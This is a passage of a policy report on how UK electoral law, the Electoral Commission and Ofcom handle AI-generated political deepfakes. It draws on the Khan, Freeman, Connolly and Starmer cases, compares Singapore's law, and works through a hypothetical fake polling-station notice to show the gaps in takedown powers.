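| False communications | Not yet in force | Fails without proof of intent to harm | Fails: losing a vote is not psychological or physical harm |
| Foreign interference | Not yet in force | Fails without a link to a foreign power | Fails without a link to a foreign power |

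In the Khan clip, a cloned voice belittled Remembrance weekend and gave priority to a pro-Palestinian march. The Metropolitan Police concluded that it was not a criminal offence. Contempt for the war dead might count as a matter of personal character, but the clip appeared about six months before London's mayoral election in May 2024. The Act generally treats someone as a candidate for local office only from around the formal notice of election, and as a candidate for Parliament only from its dissolution. The phrase "before or during an election" may extend this period a little, but probably not by six months. The two newer offences were not yet in force when the clip appeared. Antoniou of the University of Essex records that the foreign interference provisions took effect on 20 December 2023 and the false communications offence on 31 January 2024.

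Freeman's case is the only one of the three to arise in the UK after all these offences were in force. The video showed him in his Westminster office, saying he was joining Reform UK because the Conservatives had let the country down. The police told him it did not meet the test for a crime. In a March 2026 speech reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Freeman told the Commons that the police and the CPS had encouraged him to bring a test case, but that he would have had to show psychological damage and was unwilling to tell his constituents that he "cannot take a joke".

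The false communications offence requires that the sender intended harm, not that anyone suffered it. A victim's distress is at most evidence of that intent. If Freeman understood the advice correctly, it was based on the wrong test, although the right one would have been no easier to meet without knowing who made the video. He also said that the clip left his constituents deeply confused, but no offence covers causing such confusion outside an election.

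UK law deals best with the Connolly video. Ball reported that it showed her announcing that she was leaving Ireland's presidential race and that the election was off, and that it urged her supporters not to vote. Telling people that an election has been cancelled is a clear deception about its administration, so the maker could face a year in prison. Connolly won anyway, but Vijay Rangarajan of the Electoral Commission believes a similar video in a British election would "move a significant amount of votes". A prosecution months later would not recover those votes, which supports Goodman's complaint about punishing people after the event.

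### Naming deepfakes in the law

A House of Lords amendment to the *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2024), published in February 2024, would have made it a specific offence to create or share political deepfakes, with up to five years in prison. The Bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election.

Later proposals are more modest. The Electoral Commission and the Speaker's Conference, a group of MPs that examined the security of MPs, candidates and elections, have both called for section 106 to explicitly cover digitally manipulated statements. Full Fact proposes starting with formal guidance on whether the existing offences apply to AI-generated content, and amending the offences only if they don't. PoliticsHome reported that MPs planning amendments in this area were likely to focus on the impersonation of candidates.

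Mentioning AI explicitly in the law would help police officers who are unsure how electoral law applies online. It would not change the result for any of the three clips, because AI is not the reason any of them falls outside section 106. To cover Freeman's video, Parliament would have to extend the offence to political conduct and to periods when no election is near. Freeman wants a broader law against stealing a person's identity, which would protect private citizens as well as politicians.

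### The government's objection to a ban

On 30 November 2026, several peers called for a ban on AI-generated fake video and audio of politicians and candidates. The Labour peer Ayesha Hazarika cited the Connolly and Freeman videos, according to Mortimer. The government refused, saying there is no reliable way to tell whether content is AI-made.

This is a sound objection to an offence that depends on the use of AI. A clip of Keir Starmer supposedly saying that he hated Liverpool drew more than 400,000 views on a single post in 2024. Full Fact could not establish whether it came from AI, clever editing or a skilled impersonator. A prosecutor who had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that AI was used would have lost. But Full Fact found no evidence that the clip was real, and section 106 already punishes falsity, whatever the method. Parliament could define a new offence in the same way, as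 passing off a fabricated recording of a candidate as genuine. Courts could then rely on the candidate's testimony, witnesses and original footage as well as detection software.

Singapore's Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act 2024 bans online election advertising that uses digitally generated or manipulated content to realistically show a candidate saying or doing something they did not. The ban covers ordinary editing as well as AI, so officials do not have to tell the two apart. A candidate can declare that a clip is false and ask the official in charge of the election to act. The official can then order publishers and platforms to take the clip down or block it. A candidate who knowingly makes a false declaration commits an offence.

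The Singapore model answers the government's point about detection, but it relies heavily on candidates telling the truth about embarrassing recordings, and British politicians do not always tell the truth. Alistair Carmichael, a Liberal Democrat minister, falsely denied involvement in leaking a government memo before the 2015 election, and kept his seat after a court dismissed a petition under section 106. A candidate in the same position could declare a genuine recording fake and have it removed until after polling day. The threat of later punishment might not deter someone who expected to win. The law would also not have covered the Khan and Freeman cases, because it applies only from the formal start of an election until polls close.

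### Satire and free expression

The limits of section 106 exist partly to protect political argument. McCafferty and colleagues explain that the courts thought the section had to exclude political conduct to protect freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. If false statements about policy were criminal, candidates would report one another to the police over tax figures. But in the Woolas case, the court held that Article 10 did not protect statements that the publisher knew to be false, though it can protect careless mistakes.

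This leaves room for a narrow offence covering political deepfakes, which would interfere less with political debate than a general ban on false claims about policy. Voters can say whatever they like about a candidate's pension policy without forging a recording of her announcing it, and a court can decide as a question of fact whether she said the words.

Satire is harder to accommodate, because a good impression should sound like its target. Freeman defended satire even while asking for a new law, and Full Fact wants any amendment to protect it. Singapore's test is whether the clip is realistic enough for people to believe. That could cover the 2023 Starmer audio, which came from a joke account but fooled some news outlets. A test based on the publisher's intention to deceive would protect satirists, but it would also encourage forgers to claim they were joking. A court would therefore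 need to consider how the publisher presented the clip and whether they corrected people who took it seriously.

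## What the Electoral Commission and Ofcom can do

Prosecutions come too late to help voters, so CETaS also looked to the regulators. UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute warns of AI threats to general election* reported that CETaS's first briefing, in May 2024, urged Ofcom and the Electoral Commission to act quickly against misleading uses of AI. But neither regulator can order a platform to take down a deepfake just because it is false. The Commission regulates campaign finance and imprints, while Ofcom regulates broadcasters and the systems that online platforms use to deal with illegal content.

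### The Commission's powers over money and imprints

Parties and registered campaign groups must report their donations and campaign spending to the Commission, which can investigate and fine them. If a party pays a studio £30,000 for an AI-generated attack video, the Commission can check that the party declared the cost and put an imprint on the video, but it has no power to regulate whether its content is true.

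Philip Rycroft, a former senior civil servant, examined the Commission's powers in *The Rycroft Review* (2026), the UK Government's independent review of foreign money and interference in UK politics. He found that outside a formal investigation, the Commission can demand little more than donation and spending data from the parties and campaigners it regulates. It cannot ask a bank or an advertising agency who is behind a suspicious campaign while the campaign is running.

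The Commission's maximum fine is £20,000, which a large party could treat as a campaign expense. Full Fact's *Briefing on the Elections Bill* says the Representation of the People Bill would raise it to £500,000. The Bill would also let the Commission deal with more minor breaches under civil law and share information with more public bodies. The version Rycroft examined in March 2026 would not require those bodies to share information with the Commission. He recommended letting the Commission require relevant material from any person or organisation, which he thought would help it respond to election deepfakes. This power might reveal who commissioned a deepfake, but it would not get the deepfake removed. The higher fines would apply only to breaches of the rules the Commission already enforces.

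The Elections Act 2022 removed the Commission's power to prosecute, so criminal cases go to the police. Rycroft opposed restoring the power because the Commission would need expensive specialists for occasional cases, and would find it hard to help parties follow the law while prosecuting them. He preferred a national centre of police expertise. He also wanted ministers to review the sentences for political finance offences. These have a maximum of 12 months, and police can use intrusive surveillance only where they could expect a sentence of at least three years.

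Even welcome changes will take time to put into practice. Kambo (2026) reports in *Loose ends* that the government has tabled almost 300 amendments to its own Bill. The Commission's chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, told MPs in November that the timetable for training parties, candidates and volunteers was "tight".

### Ofcom's powers over broadcasters

Ofcom has much more control over television and radio than over social media. The law bans political adverts in both broadcast media, although parties receive free broadcasts under separate rules. Broadcasters must report news with due accuracy and impartiality, and give due weight to parties and independent candidates during elections. Ofcom can fine broadcasters that break the rules and, in the worst cases, revoke their licences. A channel that presented a fake recording of a candidate as genuine could therefore face sanctions even if nobody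 had committed a crime.

These rules do not apply to social media. Ofcom banned the Iranian state channel Press TV from broadcasting in the UK, but the channel still reaches many British users through its social media accounts. Hanno Fenech of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign and research group, gave this example to MPs in the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee's *Modernising Elections* (2026).

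Platforms have no duty to treat parties evenly. Ball reported that Rangarajan believes the Commission has detected "algorithmic bias" in at least one UK election, meaning that a platform had changed its recommendations to promote one political view and suppress another. Rangarajan did not name the platform, and said that UK law had no remedy.

### Foreign interference as a priority offence

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom supervises how platforms deal with illegal content. The Act's priority offences include foreign interference. Platforms must assess the risk that users will come across material that amounts to a priority offence, and must run proportionate systems to prevent this and to minimise how long such material stays up. For other offences under the Act, a platform need only remove material once it becomes aware of it.

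Ofcom publishes codes explaining how to comply. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and can take steps to disrupt its business. Ofcom assesses a platform's systems as a whole. If a hostile state's deepfake stays up for a week, Ofcom can investigate whether the platform had adequate staff and procedures, but it cannot order the platform to remove it.

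The platform decides whether each item is illegal, and it needs reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including the link to a foreign power. In April 2026, Rangarajan told MPs, in evidence published by UK Parliament, that a pro-Russian bot network called Storm-1516 was circulating an AI-generated image of Reform UK's leader, Nigel Farage, with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A platform that traced the image to the network would have good grounds to treat it as foreign interference. If a British user had made the same image as a joke, this duty would not apply.

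Rycroft considered the Act adequate for dealing with hostile states on social media, but found enforcement weak because Ofcom had not yet taken any action over foreign interference. He thought platforms were clearly able to act, because Meta and TikTok already publish records of what they have removed. Ofcom was less confident, saying in letters summarised in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Correspondence with Ofcom relating to disinformation* (2026) that the offence's high threshold made enforcement difficult. It promised stronger codes later that year. Meta and TikTok can remove networks of fake accounts under their own rules, without evidence of a crime, so their records are good evidence that platforms can act voluntarily but weaker evidence that Ofcom can force them to.

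### Platforms' own rules and the Starmer audio

Platforms' own terms of service are the main control on false material that is lawful. In October 2023, X refused to remove fake audio in which Keir Starmer appeared to swear at his staff. The Online Safety Act was not yet law, but it probably would not have required X to remove the clip, because no link to a foreign power came to light and no general election was under way.

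Similarly, the Commission asked X to remove an account that was spreading a large amount of election misinformation, and X refused because the account did not break its policies. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos described the case to the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee and said X was within its rights.

Further duties under the Act, which Rycroft expected to start in 2027, will require large platforms to enforce their terms consistently. If X's terms ban deceptive deepfakes, Ofcom will be able to check whether X applies the ban to everyone. But a platform can weaken its terms, which would leave Ofcom less to enforce.

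Changes in how platforms enforce their rules may matter as much as the rules. Fenech's organisation used an AI classifier to look for abuse in about 8 million comments aimed at politicians. It found three times as many abusive comments in the six months after Meta announced policy changes in January 2025 as in the six months before. Fenech blames weaker enforcement, though political events could explain some of the increase.

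### The Commission's warning system

Because the Electoral Commission cannot compel platforms to remove deepfakes, it has concentrated on finding them quickly. It ran its 2026 detection pilot with private suppliers and the Accelerated Capability Environment, a Home Office innovation unit. The software searched for suspect material 24 hours a day, and a human analyst reviewed whatever it flagged. The Commission said it could then work with the affected candidate or party, ask a platform to remove the material, or refer it to the police.

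The Commission now wants to warn candidates within three hours of a serious deepfake appearing, roughly the time Rangarajan thinks one takes to go viral. In a panel discussion at the Conservative Party's 2026 conference, reported by Ball, Rangarajan called the approach "perpetrator neutral" because staff do not wait to find out who made the fake.

In the May 2026 elections, analysts referred only ten of the 147 items that the software flagged, so a human needs to check the results before anyone asks for a removal. Stockwell told MPs that 900,000 posts had been analysed, and Rangarajan later put the total at about three million, but both reported ten serious cases. The totals may differ because the pilot still had several weeks to run when Stockwell spoke.

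Neither set of figures shows how many deepfakes the software missed. Rangarajan's published remarks also don't include how many of the ten items were removed, or how often staff gave a warning within three hours. The Commission has found serious fakes during a campaign, but has not yet shown that this limits the damage.

Rangarajan himself doubts that the Commission is the best body to monitor social media on a large scale. The planned National Centre for Information Defence could be better suited to this work. The chair of the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee said that seven government departments share responsibility for disinformation. When Full Fact asked two of them which bodies made the decisions, both refused to confirm or deny anything. Phoebe Arnold of Full Fact wants a public body to monitor threats, run stress tests and coordinate the response with police and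 platforms. A national centre that did this openly could warn voters sooner, but it would still need platforms to cooperate in removing lawful material.

### A fake notice two days before the vote

Suppose an anonymous account posts a video on X at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, 46 hours before polls open for a Thursday general election. The video shows a forged council notice while a clone of the local returning officer's voice falsely says that flooding has closed six polling stations and that residents can vote on Friday instead.

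By 10 a.m. a resident has phoned the council. Anyone can detect a fake like this, and the Commission's software may flag it, but the council is best placed to confirm it because its staff know which polling stations are open and so don't need to establish whether the voice came from AI.

By noon the Commission has checked with the council, within its three-hour target. Both can warn the public without special legal powers. The council can contact local radio stations and post a correction, the parties can tell their supporters, and the Commission can contradict the video nationally. Rangarajan has said the Commission will do this when false claims concern the electoral process. Some people who saw the video will still miss the correction.

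At 1 p.m. the council, the Commission and the police ask X to remove the video. X can do so immediately if it decides the video breaks its rules. Ministers can also press the company. Rycroft argues that only the government can bring platforms and other bodies together to remove illegal content in real time, as it did when Russia invaded Ukraine.

If X has refused to remove the video by 3 p.m., no regulator can compel it to do so before polling day. The Commission's takedown power covers missing imprints, and an unpaid post by a private individual doesn't need one. Candidates cannot use section 106 to get an injunction, because the video contains no statement about a candidate. Ofcom can investigate X's systems, but not in time for Thursday.

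X would have a legal duty to act if it had grounds to infer foreign interference, but on Tuesday afternoon nobody is likely to know who made the video. The video almost certainly breaks the law on undue influence, which covers deceiving voters about how an election is run. That is not a priority offence, so X has no duty to search for such material. The Act requires platforms to remove some other illegal content once someone reports it, but only if the offence has individual victims. X could argue that this offence has none because it deceives the electorate as a whole.

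On Wednesday morning the local police force's electoral offences specialist takes up the case, with advice from the City of London Police's Elections Unit. The police ask X who owns the account. Fenech told MPs that platforms have refused similar requests. If the police find the person responsible, prosecutors can bring charges, probably months after the election. The video could still be online when the polls close at 10 p.m. on Thursday, 61 hours after it appeared.

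Parliament could help by making this kind of undue influence a priority offence. X would then have to look for false voting information and minimise how long it stayed up. Ofcom still could not order X to remove this video, but X would find it harder to justify ignoring a warning from the council.

### What became of CETaS's recommendations

In May 2024, CETaS called for guidance on AI in campaigns and for voluntary agreements between the parties on how they would use it. The nearest equivalent came before the May 2026 elections, when parties shared their codes of conduct with the Commission. The Commission turned these into campaigning principles, including one against using material designed to mislead voters, and sent them to independent candidates too.

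The principles give well-meaning campaigners a common standard, but they are voluntary, and the Commission cannot fine anyone for ignoring them. Some campaigners were already testing their limits. In the April evidence published by UK Parliament, Rangarajan mentioned a party that had used a "slightly AI-generated image" and what appeared to be an AI-generated candidate in Scotland.

In November 2024, CETaS asked the government to lead a review of gaps in both regulators' powers. Rycroft carried out part of this work and considered both regulators, but his subject was foreign interference. He also thought free speech meant tolerating much of the false material that ordinary citizens produce. He therefore largely left out domestic fakes, the kind CETaS had seen most often in 2024.

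CETaS's proposal for an Ofcom code on disinformation has made less progress. Ofcom's promised changes concern illegal foreign interference. In February 2026, Fenech's organisation and its partners published their own elections code. It would require platforms to assess election risks, with Ofcom overseeing the assessments, and to make sure that candidates' reports of abuse led to an outcome. Arnold told the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee that the Public Bill Office had rejected an amendment to put the code into law.

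CETaS also wanted platforms to give trusted researchers data on harmful disinformation campaigns the platforms had identified. In 2025 Parliament gave ministers powers to provide for researchers' access, but in May 2026 Fenech said the final step was still delayed. The delay matters because Rycroft found almost no public evidence of how much divisive online content comes from hostile states, and little firm evidence of its effect on voters. With better data, researchers could study both questions. Their access would need privacy safeguards but would not restrict what anyone can say.

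### Extending the advertising ban online

Some peers want to extend the broadcast ban on political adverts to the internet. UK Parliament's *Amendment 223 to Representation of the People Bill* sets out Lord Doyle's proposal to cover services offering video or audio, such as YouTube and smart speakers. Ofcom would enforce the ban. The amendment was awaiting consideration in late 2026.

The ban would stop a party from paying to promote a deepfake on these services, but it would also stop every honest political advert. Unpaid posts would be unaffected. Andrew Lewin, a Labour MP, told the Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee that small local adverts have a useful role, for example £100 spent on a campaign for a lower speed limit. Arnold warned that if platforms stopped accepting political adverts, politicians with large followings would gain an advantage and others might become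 more extreme to attract attention. A legal ban could have the same effects.

Rycroft's narrower alternative is to ban foreign-funded political adverts and require imprints to state who paid for the rest. Demos wants a public library of paid political adverts, so that voters and journalists can see who is targeting whom. Either proposal would preserve legitimate advertising, and the library would help expose a party that showed different voters contradictory or fabricated claims.

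### Who should judge political truth?

Opponents of wider powers fear that governments would misuse them. The civil liberties group Big Brother Watch argues in its *Science Innovation and Tech Committee submission on algorithms and misinformation* (2025) that laws against "misinformation" would seriously damage free speech and invite political exploitation.

Ministers can currently set the Electoral Commission's strategy through a policy statement. Clause 78 of the Bill would abolish this power, but Baroness Finn has given notice that she will oppose the change, according to Unlock Democracy's *Electoral Commission Independence in the House of Lords*. If the Commission could rule on disputed claims about tax or immigration while ministers set its strategy, the governing party would have some influence over what its opponents could say.

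Rangarajan does not want the Commission to judge candidates' rival claims. Mistakes would also be hard to correct during a campaign. If a regulator wrongly removed a genuine recording the day before an election, restoring it the following week would be too late to inform voters.

These objections are much weaker against a power that covers only how an election is run. Whether a polling station is open is a matter of fact rather than political opinion, and the council can settle it in minutes. In January 2026 the Commission was seeking legally enforceable takedown powers, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). In April, Rangarajan told MPs that the Commission had been unable to come up with a suitable provision for the Bill, but might do so after the pilot.

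A power limited to false information about when, where and how to vote would be the easiest to draft. Parliament would still need to decide how quickly platforms must comply and who would hear appeals. The power would cover the fake polling station notice, but not the Starmer audio or the George Freeman video, because those would require a regulator to decide what a politician had really said.
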